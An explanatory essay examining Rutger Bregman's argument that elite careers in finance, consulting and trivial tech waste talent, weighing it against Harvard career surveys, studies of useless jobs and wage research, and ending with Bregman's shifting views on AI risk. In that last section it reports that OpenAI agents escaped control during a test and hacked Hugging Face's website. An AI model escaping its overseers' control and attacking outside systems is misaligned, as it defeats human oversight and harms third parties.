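# Rutger Bregman's argument that elite careers waste talent, and the place of AI in it

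## What does Bregman claim, and where does the claim come from?

Rutger Bregman, born in 1988, is a Dutch historian who writes for general readers. In *Utopia for Realists* (2014) he argued for a basic income, a fifteen-hour working week and open borders, and in *Humankind* (2019) he argued that most people are decent. Since 2022 his main subject has been careers. He believes that too many highly educated people work in consulting, finance, corporate law and trivial technology while the world's largest problems lack capable people to work on them. He proposes "moral ambition", which means combining a careerist's drive with an idealist's aims and measuring success by the good one does.

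The fullest early statement of the argument is Bregman's (2022) essay *Nee, je bent niet goed zoals je bent* ("No, you are not fine the way you are"), which the Dutch journalism platform De Correspondent published on 26 September 2022. It distinguishes two kinds of wasted talent. Many people never get the chance to contribute, and Bregman wonders how many Einsteins and Marie Curies are among the half of humanity living on less than seven dollars a day. Others get every chance and still end up in dull, useless or harmful jobs. The essay is about the second group. A full-time career lasts 80,000 hours, or 2,000 working weeks, and he considers how to use that time one of the most important moral decisions of a life. He mainly addresses teenagers and people in their twenties, and jokes that people who have already settled into domestic life are usually a lost cause.

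Bregman calls the problem *verspilling van talent*, or "waste of talent" in English interviews. His argument has also been labelled "brain waste", but that phrase does not occur in the essay and appears to be other people's paraphrase.

### Four kinds of career

Bregman sorts careers by whether a person has ambition and whether a person has morals. Under "no ambition, no morals" he puts people who write reports that nobody reads or manage colleagues who don't need managing. Since anyone can call someone else's work pointless, he relies on what people think of their own. He borrows the term "bullshit job" from the anthropologist David Graeber, who used it for a job that the person doing it believes is pointless, and cites survey percentages for how common such jobs are. He also puts plainly harmful work in this category, such as marketing addictive medicines, helping the rich evade tax, and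 selling tobacco or gambling. The fit is loose because the category is named for a person's character, but he fills it according to what jobs do to other people. A tax adviser to billionaires, for example, may be as ambitious as anyone.

"Ambition without morals" covers the graduates who join firms such as McKinsey for a fancy title, a large salary and a corner office. Bregman concedes that most consultants add something, but his central point is that they add far less than they could. They give an organisation a slightly better workflow or a clearer personnel policy, or they take one company after another through the same standardised sustainability project. He grants that this is fine work and that somebody has to do it. But even at their best, he argues, these very talented people make others only a little more productive, and they seldom found an organisation, invent anything or work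 on the largest problems of the day.

Bregman's objection compares what people do with what they could have done instead, so evidence that consultants raise their clients' profits would not answer it. He was less careful when he spoke to Devex, a news outlet for the aid sector, about consultancy and finance: "I'm not saying all that is totally useless, but it sort of is." In an interview for *Power to Truth*, a web series from the Corporations and Society Initiative at Stanford's business school, he again insisted that not all of the work is useless. His argument depends only on this milder claim, which is easier to defend.

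Bregman is almost as critical of people with morals but no ambition. He has in mind young people who want a part-time job that is also a passion, and who define a good life by what they avoid: flying, meat, children and plastic straws. At best, he writes, their impact is so small that they might as well not have existed. He also thinks "woke" activists don't go far enough, because they raise awareness when change depends on knowing how to build a coalition, who matters on which committee, and which comma to move in which protocol. Good consultants and corporate lawyers have these skills, so he wants to recruit from those professions. He describes morally ambitious people as combining the energy of Coolblue, a Dutch online electronics shop, with the goals of Unicef.

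### The doctor who left medicine

One of his three models for the fourth kind of career is Lucia Coulter, who studied medicine and worked as a doctor in London. Bregman writes that she loved the hospital but realised that one extra doctor in a rich country makes a limited difference. So she founded the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity that fights lead poisoning in poor countries, and with her team persuaded the government of Malawi to regulate lead in paint more strictly. Bregman puts the result at about 43,000 additional years of life and better health for 215,000 children. He estimates that she would have saved around twenty lives in her whole career if she had remained a doctor, whereas she saves thousands as a founder.

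Twenty sounds low for a lifetime in a hospital because it counts only the "extra" lives saved. A doctor may help to save far more patients than that, but if Coulter had not taken the post, the hospital would have hired someone else, and most of those patients would have lived anyway. Her counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without her. Far less of her work on lead paint would have been done without her, because almost nobody else was working on the problem.

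The estimated gap between the two careers needs some correction, but it is large enough to remain after substantial reductions. At sixty years per life, 43,000 life-years come to roughly 700 lives, so "thousands" assumes that the charity repeats its Malawian success in other countries. The founder's total also needs to be reduced, like the doctor's, because colleagues, donors and Malawian officials all contributed, and someone else might have taken up lead paint a few years later. Coulter's success shows how much a founder can achieve, but not how often founders succeed. If one in ten such charities succeeds and saves 2,000 lives, a new founder can expect to save 200, still ten times the doctor's figure. If only one in a hundred succeeds, the two careers come out level.

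Bregman writes that morally ambitious people choose a cause by asking how large a problem is, whether effective solutions exist and how neglected it is. In English, these tests are usually called scale, tractability and neglectedness. He argues that lead poisoning meets all three, because one in three children worldwide has a dangerous concentration of lead in the blood, about a million people die of it each year, and workable plans exist that hardly anyone pursues. He calls such a problem a gap in the market. Neglectedness matters for the same reason as in the example of the extra doctor, since the fewer people work on a problem, the less likely it is that somebody else would have done what a newcomer does. Bregman ends the essay by saying that the morally ambitious can make a difference precisely because so many people waste their talent. His advice therefore loses some force as more people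 take it, since the thousandth lead campaigner would be in much the same position as the extra London doctor.

The tests come from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with money or a career. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of its pioneers, is another of Bregman's models (the third is Leah Garcés, who persuaded more than fifty large American companies to stop selling eggs from caged hens). Bregman credits the movement's donations with saving at least 100,000 lives, which he calls a conservative estimate. The 80,000 hours also have a precedent. Jacobin's *Rich and Successful Enough to Be Moral* (2025) points to *80,000 Hours*, a 2016 book by Benjamin Todd, one of the movement's founders, that makes a similar plea.

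Bregman mostly adds a different appeal to the reader. He writes less about obligation than about honour, which he takes from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah to mean wanting to deserve respect as well as to receive it, and he asks readers whose respect they want. He has also kept some distance from effective altruism. Regina Munch, who reviewed his later book for Commonweal, found that it expressed mixed feelings about the movement and warned against the sort of altruist who feels guilty about ice cream. But he told the Corporations and Society Initiative that he was increasingly interested in "earning to give", the practice of taking a well-paid job in order to donate from it. He cited Friedrich Engels, whose work at the family cotton mill paid the bills while Karl Marx wrote *Das Kapital*. This interest is hard to reconcile with his attack on finance, since a banker who gives away half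 a salary could pass the counterfactual test.

### Unused potential and trivial products

Bregman objects to consulting because it leaves the potential of the people who do it unused, whereas his criticism of Silicon Valley starts with the product. His examples in the 2022 essay are Dutch start-ups: a subscription for electric toothbrush heads, yet another investment app and yet another mattress company. He has nothing against any of them, but asks what their founders might have achieved had they worked to save the 5.4 million babies and toddlers who die each year of easily preventable conditions. He exempts companies whose purpose he admires, such as the makers of a solar-powered car, cultured meat and a nasal spray against viruses, so his complaint is not about technology or business as such. By the time of the Stanford interview his criticism was sharper, and he compared some tech ventures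 to new forms of addiction, like gambling.

The best-known line in this part of the argument comes from Jeff Hammerbacher, whom Bregman calls only "that former Facebook employee" in the essay. Hammerbacher, a mathematician, worked for about ten months at the investment bank Bear Stearns, joined Facebook in 2006 as one of its first hundred employees, and left in 2008. The line originated in an interview for BusinessWeek's *This Tech Bubble Is Different* (2011), where he said, "The best minds of my generation are thinking about how to make people click ...", and added, "That sucks." By then he had co-founded Cloudera, a data-analysis company, and liked to ask how the world would differ if the advertising firms had used their computing infrastructure on unsolved problems in science. Like Bregman's complaint about consultants, his was about the work talented people could have been doing instead,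 and he bore no grudge against friends who stayed in the business. The article also includes the counterargument that advertising pays for free search and maps, and that Google was already spending some of the profit on hard engineering such as self-driving cars.

Bregman sometimes makes a harsher charge against finance. In *Why Garbagemen Should Earn More Than Bankers*, an essay he drew from *Utopia for Realists*, he accuses much of the sector of shifting wealth around or destroying it. He compares two strikes. New York declared a state of emergency within days when its refuse collectors stopped work in 1968. Ireland's bank employees went on strike for six months in 1970, and the economy kept growing while pubs vouched for their customers' cheques. He admits that Irish companies found it harder to raise capital for big investments, and that the improvised banking shows people need some kind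 of financial sector. He already laments in this essay the thousands of bright minds lost to complex financial products.

The strikes measure something different from the Coulter example, however. A strike shows what happens when a whole occupation stops work, and doctors are among the most valuable workers by that measure. Counterfactual impact is the difference made by one person more or less. By that measure Coulter was right to leave medicine, because one more doctor can add little even when the occupation is indispensable.

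Others had made the complaint about elite graduates before 2022. In his Guardian column *Amputating Life Close to Its Base*, Monbiot (2015) listed finance, management consultancy, advertising, public relations and lobbying among the "useless occupations" that consume thousands of the brightest students. He blamed the universities for letting recruiters capture these students.

Bregman now uses the term "Bermuda Triangle" for the places where graduates disappear. It comes from his friend Simon van Teutem, a writer for De Correspondent and doctoral student at Oxford. The interviewer in Prospect's *Rutger Bregman thinks our best days are ahead of us* (2024) credited van Teutem with the term before van Teutem's book, *De bermudadriehoek van talent*, came out in 2025. The three corners are finance, consulting and corporate law, according to the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell (2025).

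Van Teutem, who did internships at BNP Paribas, Morgan Stanley and McKinsey, has an explanation for why people join such firms and stay. He says in Univers' *Students look too much at what their environment thinks is cool* that money is not the main draw at first. The firms promise a springboard that lets students put off choosing a career and still become anything afterwards. This appeals to people who have always been near the top of the class, because they cannot fail at a plan that stays abstract. He told Fortune (2025) that everyone says the banking job is only a foot in the door, and then they stay. He criticises the public sector, which he thinks recruits badly, more than the graduates, though he grants that Bregman's appeal to the individual has some merit. If he is right, better recruitment by the public sector may change more people's choices than a more persuasive argument would.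 Bregman has acted on something like this view by co-founding the School for Moral Ambition, a non-profit that moves talented people into work on neglected problems.

### The book and the Reith Lectures

Bregman expanded the essay into a book, *Moral Ambition*, which appeared in Dutch in 2024 and in English in 2025. He told the political scientist Yascha Mounk (2025) that he had spent a decade writing about what the world should fix while hoping that other people would do the work. He ended the essay on garbagemen by calling for taxes, universities and the economy to be reinvented so that useful work pays, but in the book he asks readers to change jobs.

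The book has the same thesis as the essay, and Munch quotes it in Commonweal: "Of all things wasted in our throwaway times, the greatest is wasted talent." Much of the new material is about how people win. Bregman compares Thomas Clarkson, who helped to build the British movement against the slave trade, with Matthieu Ricard, a Buddhist monk of thirty years, and concludes that Ricard, though serene, did little for anyone else. He also mocks the "Noble Loser", who holds the right opinions and changes nothing. Clarkson, by contrast, got further with the British public once he stressed how many sailors died on slave ships, and Bregman concludes that campaigners should accept the right result even when it comes about for the wrong reasons.

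Bregman cites the American consumer advocate Ralph Nader as evidence that elite graduates will move into other work if someone asks them. He told the Corporations and Society Initiative that a third of Harvard Law School at one point applied to work for Nader, whose group left its "fingerprints" on more than two dozen pieces of federal legislation. These students were among the most sought-after candidates for corporate law jobs, and they applied to work on product safety and government secrecy.

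In 2025 Bregman gave the BBC's annual Reith Lectures, which he titled *Moral Revolution*, and turned from graduates to the elite as a whole. Bella Caledonia's *What history teaches us about our future* (2025) quotes the opening of the first lecture, where he names "immorality and unseriousness" as the defining traits of today's leaders. The journalist Robert Bruce, writing in the magazine of the accountants' body ACCA, quotes another passage from the same lecture, in which Bregman complains that society has trained a new class of "compliance officers, ESG auditors, sustainability verifiers and data protection consultants" in place of builders and creators. This extends the essay's remark about standardised sustainability projects, but it goes further than his own examples support, because Coulter's achievement in Malawi was a regulation limiting lead in paint, which has no effect unless somebody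 checks the paint.

Bruce also quotes the boldest version of the thesis, without saying which lecture it comes from. Bregman said the biggest problem in the world is not climate change, future pandemics or democratic collapse, but that "far too many brilliant minds are working on everything but those problems". This cannot be literally true, since misplaced talent matters only because the other problems do. It makes more sense as a claim that the world is short of skilled people rather than money, knowledge or public agreement. Bregman made that kind of argument about tax at Stanford, saying that voters across the political spectrum already think the system is unfair and that the hard part is finding people with the expertise to reform it.

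In other passages that Bruce quotes, Bregman blames zoning codes for blocking new housing and permits for delaying wind farms with years of paperwork. More engineers would not fix the permit delays, but people who know how to rewrite a permit system might. Those people would resemble Nader's lawyers more than the builders of high-speed rail, whose work Bregman also considers a better use of bright minds than "polishing PowerPoints at McKinsey". He wants an elite whose members earn their standing by "massive positive impact" rather than by family, money or diplomas.

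In the third lecture he returned to the politics of his earlier books. BBC Radio 4's *A conspiracy of decency* (2025) describes his call for a "realist utopia" with a universal basic income, fairer taxation and responsible regulation of technology. It also describes a belief, running through the series, that small committed groups can start moral revolutions. He had treated career choice and public policy in separate books, but here he joined them, asking the talented few to campaign for the institutions that *Utopia for Realists* had called for. He turned to AI in the fourth lecture, which he gave at Stanford.

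## Do the figures support the claim?

Bregman's best-known figure, from the 2022 essay, is that 45 percent of Harvard alumni go to work in finance or consulting. He later gave Devex the same percentage for "Harvard graduates". The figure is roughly right for the smaller group of final-year undergraduates about to start a job, though the share is well below 45 percent in the most recent classes.

### Harvard seniors and Dutch high achievers

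The Harvard Crimson, Harvard's student newspaper, surveys each graduating class. *How Harvard Careerism Killed the Classroom*, an opinion piece in the paper, says that more than 40 percent of "working seniors" went into consulting or finance in 2022, and fewer than 4 percent into non-profit or public-service work. These figures leave out seniors who went on to graduate school, took a fellowship or had no plans yet. They also cover only first jobs, so they cannot show where Harvard's alumni work later in their careers.

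*The Graduating Class of 2025* (Schisgall, 2025) reported that 21 percent of the seniors entering work that year chose finance and 14 percent consulting. *The Graduating Class of 2026* (Avila Edwards, Hsu and Mete, 2026) found that nearly a fifth of those entering work chose finance and 17 percent consulting. Only 64 percent of the 2025 class and 62 percent of the 2026 class were going straight into work, so the two industries together took between a fifth and a quarter of all seniors. Harvard's careers office got similar results in its own surveys. According to the Harvard Independent, each industry took 11 percent in 2012, and in 2015 finance took 13 percent and consulting 10 percent.

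The share also moves with the economy. Bhayani reported in *Surveying the Class* that it fell from 47 percent of seniors seeking full-time work in 2007 to about a fifth in 2009, after the financial crisis brought down some of the banks that recruited on campus.

| Class | Finance and consulting, share of seniors entering work | With technology | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 47% | – | Bhayani |
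| 2009 | about 20% | – | Bhayani |
| 2022 | over 40% | 58% | The Harvard Crimson |
| 2025 | 35% | 53% | Schisgall |
| 2026 | about 36% | about 51% | Avila Edwards and colleagues |

The seniors of 2009 turned to education and health instead. If a bad year for banks can halve the number of graduates who join them, many of those graduates have no strong attachment to banking. This fits Simon van Teutem's view that students go where the recruiters are.

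Accounts that put the share at half the class usually count technology along with finance and consulting. Harvard Magazine's *Commencement Confetti* does this for 2024, and so does Fortune, which compares that half with one in twenty Harvard graduates in the 1970s and one in four about twenty years later. The two earlier figures cover careers such as finance and consulting. Without technology, the latest share is about 35 percent, still seven times the share in the 1970s.

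Jacobin's *College Students* (2024) reports a similar pattern at Georgetown, where nearly a quarter of the graduates who entered work in 2023 went into investment banking and financial services. The former US labour secretary Robert Reich objects that graduates chasing money are still a minority, and that most join non-profits, enter politics or become teachers, health workers or scientists. The Harvard surveys support his claim about the minority, at least if technology jobs are excluded, but they do not suggest that large numbers of graduates enter public service.

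Bregman writes that 40 percent of Dutch students with high grades want to work for large consultancies such as McKinsey or the Boston Consulting Group. He describes the source only as a poll from a few years earlier and gives neither its sample nor its question. Even a good poll of this kind would measure only the firms' appeal. Far fewer students get an offer than want one, and a student who can select several employers in the poll may select McKinsey without preferring it.

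### What workers think of their own jobs

Bregman's other percentages concern useless work in general. He writes that 8 percent of employees consider their own job useless and another 17 percent doubt whether it adds anything to society. The numbers come from *Socially Useless Jobs*, by the economists Dur and van Lent, which uses a 2015 survey of more than 27,000 workers in 37 countries. Eight percent of them disagreed with the statement "My job is useful to society", 17 percent neither agreed nor disagreed, and close to 75 percent agreed. Dur and van Lent read the neutral answer as doubt, as Bregman does, but some of the workers who gave it may have had no opinion.

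Bregman adds that quite a few of these workers have splendid diplomas. Some must, but workers with more education were, if anything, slightly less likely to call their jobs useless. The problem has not grown steadily either, since the share was 6 percent in 1989, 10 percent in 1997 and 6 percent again in 2005. The breakdown by occupation fits his argument better. Eleven percent of workers in business called their jobs useless, against 3 percent in the public sector. According to Money, the share was 21 percent in sales, marketing and public relations, 15 percent among finance managers and 14 percent among economists. But it was also close to 14 percent among assemblers and machine operators, hardly lower than among finance managers.

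David Graeber assumed that between 20 and 50 percent of jobs were pointless. He cited a British poll in which 37 percent of workers said their job made no meaningful contribution to the world, though people with useful jobs, such as plumbers, might say that too. Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2022), in *Alienation Is Not ‘Bullshit’*, tested his theory with a European survey that asked how often people had "the feeling of doing useful work". Of nearly 30,000 employees in 2015, 4.8 percent answered "rarely" or "never", down from more than 7 percent ten years earlier. Graeber also predicted that useless jobs would cluster in finance, law and administration, but only 1.9 percent of business and administration professionals felt their work was useless, compared with 9.7 percent of refuse collectors and other workers in elementary occupations. He blamed student debt as well, yet young British graduates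 were half as likely as young people without a degree to feel their work was useless.

American data support the theory better. In *‘Bullshit’ After All?*, the sociologist Simon Walo (2023) tested whether occupation matters once working conditions are taken into account. According to the University of Zurich's *Many people feel their jobs are pointless*, he analysed the answers of 1,811 workers, 19 percent of whom rarely or never felt that they had a positive impact on society and did useful work. Among people whose jobs were equally routine, independent and well managed, those in business, finance and sales were more than twice as likely as others to find their jobs socially useless. Before the adjustment for working conditions, the share was highest in transport and moving goods, at 31.7 percent according to HR Dive, and lowest in education, at 4.6 percent.

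The wording may explain part of the difference between the two studies. An accountant who has saved a client money has done useful work, so would answer yes to the European question, but may hesitate when an American interviewer asks about the community. Soffia and colleagues think "useful" is the right test, because Graeber required only that a job supply something people want. The American question about the community suits Bregman's argument better.

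Neither question measures social value, though. A refuse collector may feel useless because the manager is a bully or the work is monotonous, even though New York's 1968 strike showed how much the city depended on that work. Someone who sells tobacco may consider the job useful because they sincerely believe that adults should be free to smoke. People who don't mind doing useless work are also overrepresented in jobs that their holders call useless. Dur and van Lent therefore write that they cannot tell from their data whether society wastes human resources on a large scale.

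The surveys also don't cover what the same person might have achieved elsewhere, and Bregman's argument about consultants depends on that comparison.

### Pay and immorality

Bregman thinks people in useless or harmful jobs earn more than average because they want compensation for doing the work. Economists call this extra pay a compensating wage differential. If many people refuse a job because they find it dangerous, dirty or shameful, employers must raise the wage until enough people accept. Bregman illustrates the idea with a chart from a Swiss study of how pay in an industry relates to how immoral people consider the industry.

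The 2024 version of that study, *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber), compared wages in the Swiss labour force survey from 2010 to 2016 with 177 students' ratings of industries from "very moral" to "very immoral". The researchers had picked the industries themselves, so they had assistants who did not know the hypothesis choose fifty industries, which a new group of 45 students and a broadly representative sample of 303 Swiss residents then rated. Industries rated more immoral paid more in all three groups' ratings. After allowing for differences such as age, experience and managerial duties, an industry rated one standard deviation more immoral paid between 7 and 15 percent more per hour.

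These wage data are correlational, and immoral industries may pay more for reasons other than their immorality. The researchers therefore created labour markets in the laboratory, where six participants at a time competed to be hired as advisers. In one version, the adviser had to recommend a harmless option to a client. In the other, the adviser had to recommend the one option out of ten that cost the client money and reduced a donation for malaria treatment, and assure the client that it was the best. The dishonest job paid persistently higher wages and went more often to participants who had been more willing to lie for money in an earlier game.

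The study by Schneider and colleagues is good evidence that people demand extra pay for work they consider immoral. It covers only part of Bregman's target, since the industries picked as immoral were gambling, tobacco, weapons, banking and credit, but not consulting. Work that people consider immoral also isn't necessarily harmful. Schneider and colleagues quote Adam Smith, who thought that opera singers and dancers earned exorbitant rewards in 1776 because the public looked down on their professions.

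For work that is merely useless, the evidence goes against Bregman's explanation of why people in such jobs earn well. Dur and van Lent, whose study is the source of his 8 percent, found that people who care about being useful are less satisfied in a useless job. If useless jobs paid extra, the pay would offset part of this loss in satisfaction, so the estimated loss would be larger when comparing workers on equal pay. The estimate hardly changed when they made that comparison, which suggests that useless jobs carry no pay premium.

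A second experiment by Schneider and colleagues raises a difficulty for the advice that good people should leave bad industries. The number of jobs was fixed, so refusing an immoral job only passed it to somebody else, and whoever took it could pay to reduce the harm. A person who cared only about results had reason to accept, but morally motivated participants mostly refused. In a real tobacco firm or bank, refusals like these would leave the decisions to people who care less. However, the participants who took the immoral job reduced harm more often than the researchers had expected, possibly because the higher pay made doing so easier to afford.

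In *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2023) found that workers earn substantially less in more sustainable firms. They suggest that people who value sustainability accept lower pay to work there. A graduate who follows Bregman's advice would probably earn less.

### Students' life goals

In interviews, Bregman often cites the American Freshman Survey, which has asked new students about their priorities every year since the late 1960s. He told the podcast The Great Simplification that more than 90 percent of students then considered a meaningful philosophy of life one of their most important goals, while 50 percent said the same of making money. He said the figures today are 50 percent for a philosophy of life and around 90 percent for money, "a total reversal of priorities". Big Think quotes him as saying that in the 1970s, between 70 and 80 percent chose a philosophy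 of life and between 40 and 50 percent chose money. Both versions describe a shift in the same direction, but the earlier gap between the two goals is smaller in the second.

His percentages add up to about 140 in each period, so many students, including today's, must want both money and a philosophy of life. The survey also covers American students in general, and the student population has changed since the 1960s. Young people from poorer families, who have more reason to worry about income, are now more likely to go to college. The podcast's host, Nate Hagens, suggested that fear and insecurity might explain the change in students' goals. Bregman answered that the cause was a desire for status, and that what earns status can change.

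The 2026 Harvard survey by Avila Edwards and colleagues gives Bregman some support. More than half of those entering consulting or finance said salary or prestige was their main reason, compared with 13 percent of other graduates. But insecurity cannot fully explain these recruits' choices, because seniors from families earning over $500,000 a year were the most likely to choose finance.

### Does going there waste their talent?

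The number of able people entering an industry is evidence of waste only if they would do more good elsewhere. *The Allocation of Talent* (1991), by the economists Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, sets out the basic argument. Able people go where ability earns the most. If that is in starting and improving businesses, their inventions raise everyone's income, but if it is in rent-seeking, which means capturing wealth that others have created, they grow rich while the economy slows. Across countries, the three economists found that economies with more engineering students grew faster and those with more law students grew more slowly. This comparison cannot prove that lawyers cause stagnation, but the model explains how high salaries can draw able people into less useful work.

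In *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent* (2017), Benjamin Lockwood, Charles Nathanson and Glen Weyl tried to measure the externalities of different professions, meaning the costs and benefits of a job that fall on people other than the worker and the employer. Dur and van Lent summarise their estimates as negative for finance and law. That supports Bregman's harsher claim about finance, although Lockwood and his co-authors regard the available estimates as very uncertain. They also conclude that taxes and subsidies aimed at particular professions would achieve far more than a general income tax, which would make the remedy more a matter for governments than for the consciences of graduates.

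In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested the effects of consulting in an experiment. They gave randomly chosen plants of large Indian textile firms several months of free advice from an international consultancy, while a control group received only a short diagnosis. The consultants introduced routines for quality control, maintenance and stock-keeping. Productivity rose by about 17 percent in the first year.

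This is much more than the "slightly better workflow" Bregman credits consultants with. But the Indian plants had lacked basic routines, so a well-run European bank has less to gain from the same advice. The experiment also measured the effect of having a team of consultants rather than none, whereas if a graduate turns McKinsey down, it hires the next applicant. Bloom's result supports the value of consulting as an occupation, but doesn't show how much one more brilliant recruit adds to it.

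The same reasoning limits Bregman's case, which requires that recruits could take other jobs where they would make a larger difference. The Harvard figures show that plenty of people might be available to fill such jobs, but not how many of the jobs exist.

### Leaving early, learning skills, giving money away

Defenders of these careers reply that first jobs don't last. A graduate who leaves consulting after three years has spent roughly 6,000 of Bregman's 80,000 hours there and has the rest for other work. Most Harvard seniors seem to have a similar plan. In 2025, only 8 percent told Schisgall that they hoped to be working in finance in ten years, and fewer than 1 percent named consulting. Health, law and academia were more popular.

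These are hopes, and Bregman doubts that people act on them. He writes that people past thirty rarely change course, and that they soon get stuck in an average job with "golden handcuffs", unable to spare any time or income. He offers no data for either claim. Van Teutem has observed the same thing among bankers, and The Daily Utah Chronicle (2025) cites a warning from the Harvard professor Mihir Desai that fifteen years at a hedge fund will change a person. Bregman thinks good work changes people too. He told The Great Simplification that people who take it up for the prestige often come to care about the cause, as Thomas Clarkson did after entering an essay contest on slavery to win first prize. If work changes people in this way, graduates who spend a few years at a bank risk losing the hopes they started with. Only a study that followed the same graduates for a decade or more could show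 how often they act on those hopes.

It is harder for Bregman to reject the claim that consulting and finance teach useful skills, because he wants to recruit people who have them. He often points out that ten of the twelve founders of the British Society for the Abolition of the Slave Trade were entrepreneurs. Their business experience presumably helped them build an organisation. But running companies is different training from advising them, and Clarkson had no business career before he took up the cause at 25. Skills learned in consulting or finance also help with the world's neglected problems only if the people who have them eventually leave those jobs.

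People can donate without leaving their jobs, and by Bregman's own numbers, donations can do a great deal of good. His essay credits effective altruists with saving 100,000 lives, for which they had donated hundreds of millions of dollars, or a few thousand dollars per life. If a life costs $5,000 to save, a banker who earns $130,000 and gives away a tenth would save about 2.6 lives a year, and within eight years would pass the twenty that Bregman allots to a doctor's entire career. Nearly a third of the 2026 seniors going into finance expected to earn more than $130,000 in their first year. Most of the benefit would be additional, since the person who would otherwise have had the job would probably have given less.

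Bregman practises a version of this himself. When *Humankind* sold better than he had expected, he pledged 10 percent of his income to effective charities through Giving What We Can, which William MacAskill co-founded. He made the pledge public to hold himself to it, and says he began to see his donations as a "moral portfolio" that he wanted to enlarge. His warning about golden handcuffs still applies to bankers who plan to start giving once they can afford it, but less to those who make the pledge before their first bonus.

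## How do AI and AI safety figure in the argument?

To call a career wasted, one must first decide which problems matter, and Bregman has changed his mind about AI. He used to think that young researchers who worked on the danger of rogue AI were wasting their talent, but in November 2026 he told his readers to panic about that danger. The researchers' field, AI safety, covers research and policy work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from systems that escape human control.

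Bregman gives no date for his earlier opinion, but he recalls it next to a joke about ChatGPT that he laughed at in 2024, the year *Moral Ambition* came out in Dutch. By the following year he was discussing the ethics of AI. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Can AI Lead Us to the Good Life?* (2025) introduces a podcast interview with him with the question of whether building a technology that could either save the world or destroy it is a moral pursuit. It describes such questions as central to the book. In the interview he said that the death of work might not be such a bad thing.

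### AI as the new alcohol

According to the Corporations and Society Initiative, Bregman used his fourth Reith Lecture, given at Stanford's business school on 11 November 2025, to warn that AI may become another mistake like farming. The scientist Jared Diamond once called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race" because it brought hierarchy and oppression to people who had lived as equals.

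In an extract from the lecture, *Tempering the power of the machine*, Bregman describes a race to create "alien minds" that their makers don't understand and may not be able to control. But most of his examples in the extract concern the effects of technology on its users. American teenagers spend 70 percent less time hosting or attending parties than they did in 2003, and he expects AI companions and personalised pornography to do to relationships what junk food has done to nourishment.

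Bregman's model for a response is the temperance movement, which campaigned against alcohol in the nineteenth century and won higher taxes, stricter licensing and, in the United States, a constitutional ban. He told Silicon Valley that it was "awakening a dragon" of public anger, and predicted mass resistance to the AI arms race, similar to the protests against nuclear weapons. He cited polls in which people favoured more regulation by three to one.

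The comparison suits addictive apps better than machines that escape control. A government that sets the tax on gin too low can raise it the next year, but it might not get a second chance with a system that nobody can switch off. Temperance is also an awkward example of success, since the United States repealed its ban in 1933. Bregman uses Prohibition mainly to warn companies about what can happen when they ignore public anger.

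The lecture also made his complaint about talent harsher by presenting some work as harmful as well as wasteful. In 2022 he had nothing against the founders of toothbrush and mattress companies, but thought they could have done something better. Now he said that many of "our brightest minds" were building a "Moloch", a machine that devours attention, named after the god to whom people in the Bible sacrifice children.

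### Climate denial on the left

By mid-2026 Bregman was directing his anger at people who thought AI was overrated. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, an essay and video for his newsletter, he compares them to climate deniers. Deniers on the right first said the climate wasn't warming, then that people weren't the cause, then that warming wouldn't be so bad. He thinks the left has retreated in the same way, from "it's a parrot" to "it can't reason" to "it's a bubble". His targets include the linguist Noam Chomsky, as well as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who called language models "stochastic parrots". He grants that they were right about biased training data, energy use and the flood of machine-made text.

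Bregman's main evidence is a graph from METR, a research group that tests AI models. METR measures how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model can complete about half the time. Bregman gives 30 seconds for 2022, four minutes for 2023, 40 minutes for 2024, six hours for 2025 and twelve hours for early 2026, and says that AI capabilities double every three months. His figures match those in the newsletter Understanding AI for successive models. The rise from 40 minutes in December 2024 to twelve hours in February 2026 is just over four doublings in fourteen months, or one every three and a half months.

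However, the graph covers software tasks, not AI capabilities in general, and its upper end is imprecise. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that of the 170 tasks in METR's original set, 66 take a person no more than thirty seconds and only seven belong to a group of research tasks that take at least eight hours. METR has since revised the set, but its researchers still find the newest models hard to place on the graph. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that capabilities relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure. Bregman's claim that progress is fast does not depend on the exact doubling time.

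In this essay, Bregman considers concentrated power the deepest danger. Rulers historically had to bargain with their subjects because they needed them for taxes, soldiers and labour, whereas rulers who live off oil can ignore their subjects. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI equivalent the "intelligence curse". If machines do most of the work, their owners no longer need everyone else.

Bregman nevertheless rejects a moratorium, because he thinks that if California stops building data centres, Texas will build them, and if Texas stops, Abu Dhabi will. He wants international treaties like those on nuclear weapons, and he wants Europe, which has less than 7 percent of the world's computing power, to build far more. He also wants "way, way more AI expertise and talent inside the government", and praises Britain's AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced models much as a drug regulator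 evaluates medicines.

This last proposal applies his talent argument to AI, since governments need people whom private firms can pay more. But it conflicts with his complaint in the first Reith Lecture about compliance officers and auditors, because the staff of the AI Security Institute are inspectors.

Bregman's description of AI denial as a problem of the left quickly became outdated. In September 2026, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) told readers of The Nation, one of the best-known American magazines of the left, to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. It appeared after OpenAI reported that some of its agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked the website of another company, Hugging Face.

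### "What a waste of talent"

Exactly a year after the Stanford lecture, Bregman published *Yes, you should panic about AI* (2026). In it he admits that when he met young researchers who had devoted their careers to the danger of rogue AI, he thought "what a waste of talent". He had been listening to critics who said AI would not get much better. Then AI kept learning things they had ruled out, and OpenAI published more than 700 papers with solutions to hundreds of open problems in mathematics. So he compared the experts' track records. He writes that one group says reasonable things and has been wrong for a decade, while another says insane things and has been right.

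Ed Zitron, who writes a popular newsletter against the AI industry and runs a public relations firm, represents the first group. Bregman reports that the engineer Dan Luu checked 26 of Zitron's predictions and found all but one wrong. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu discusses one from November 2024, when Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue rose 22 percent in 2025 and another 30 percent in the first half of 2026. *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) quotes others from the list. Zitron thought the coding company Cursor could not plausibly sell for as much as $10 billion, but it sold for $60 billion. He also expected the AI bubble to pop by the middle of 2026.

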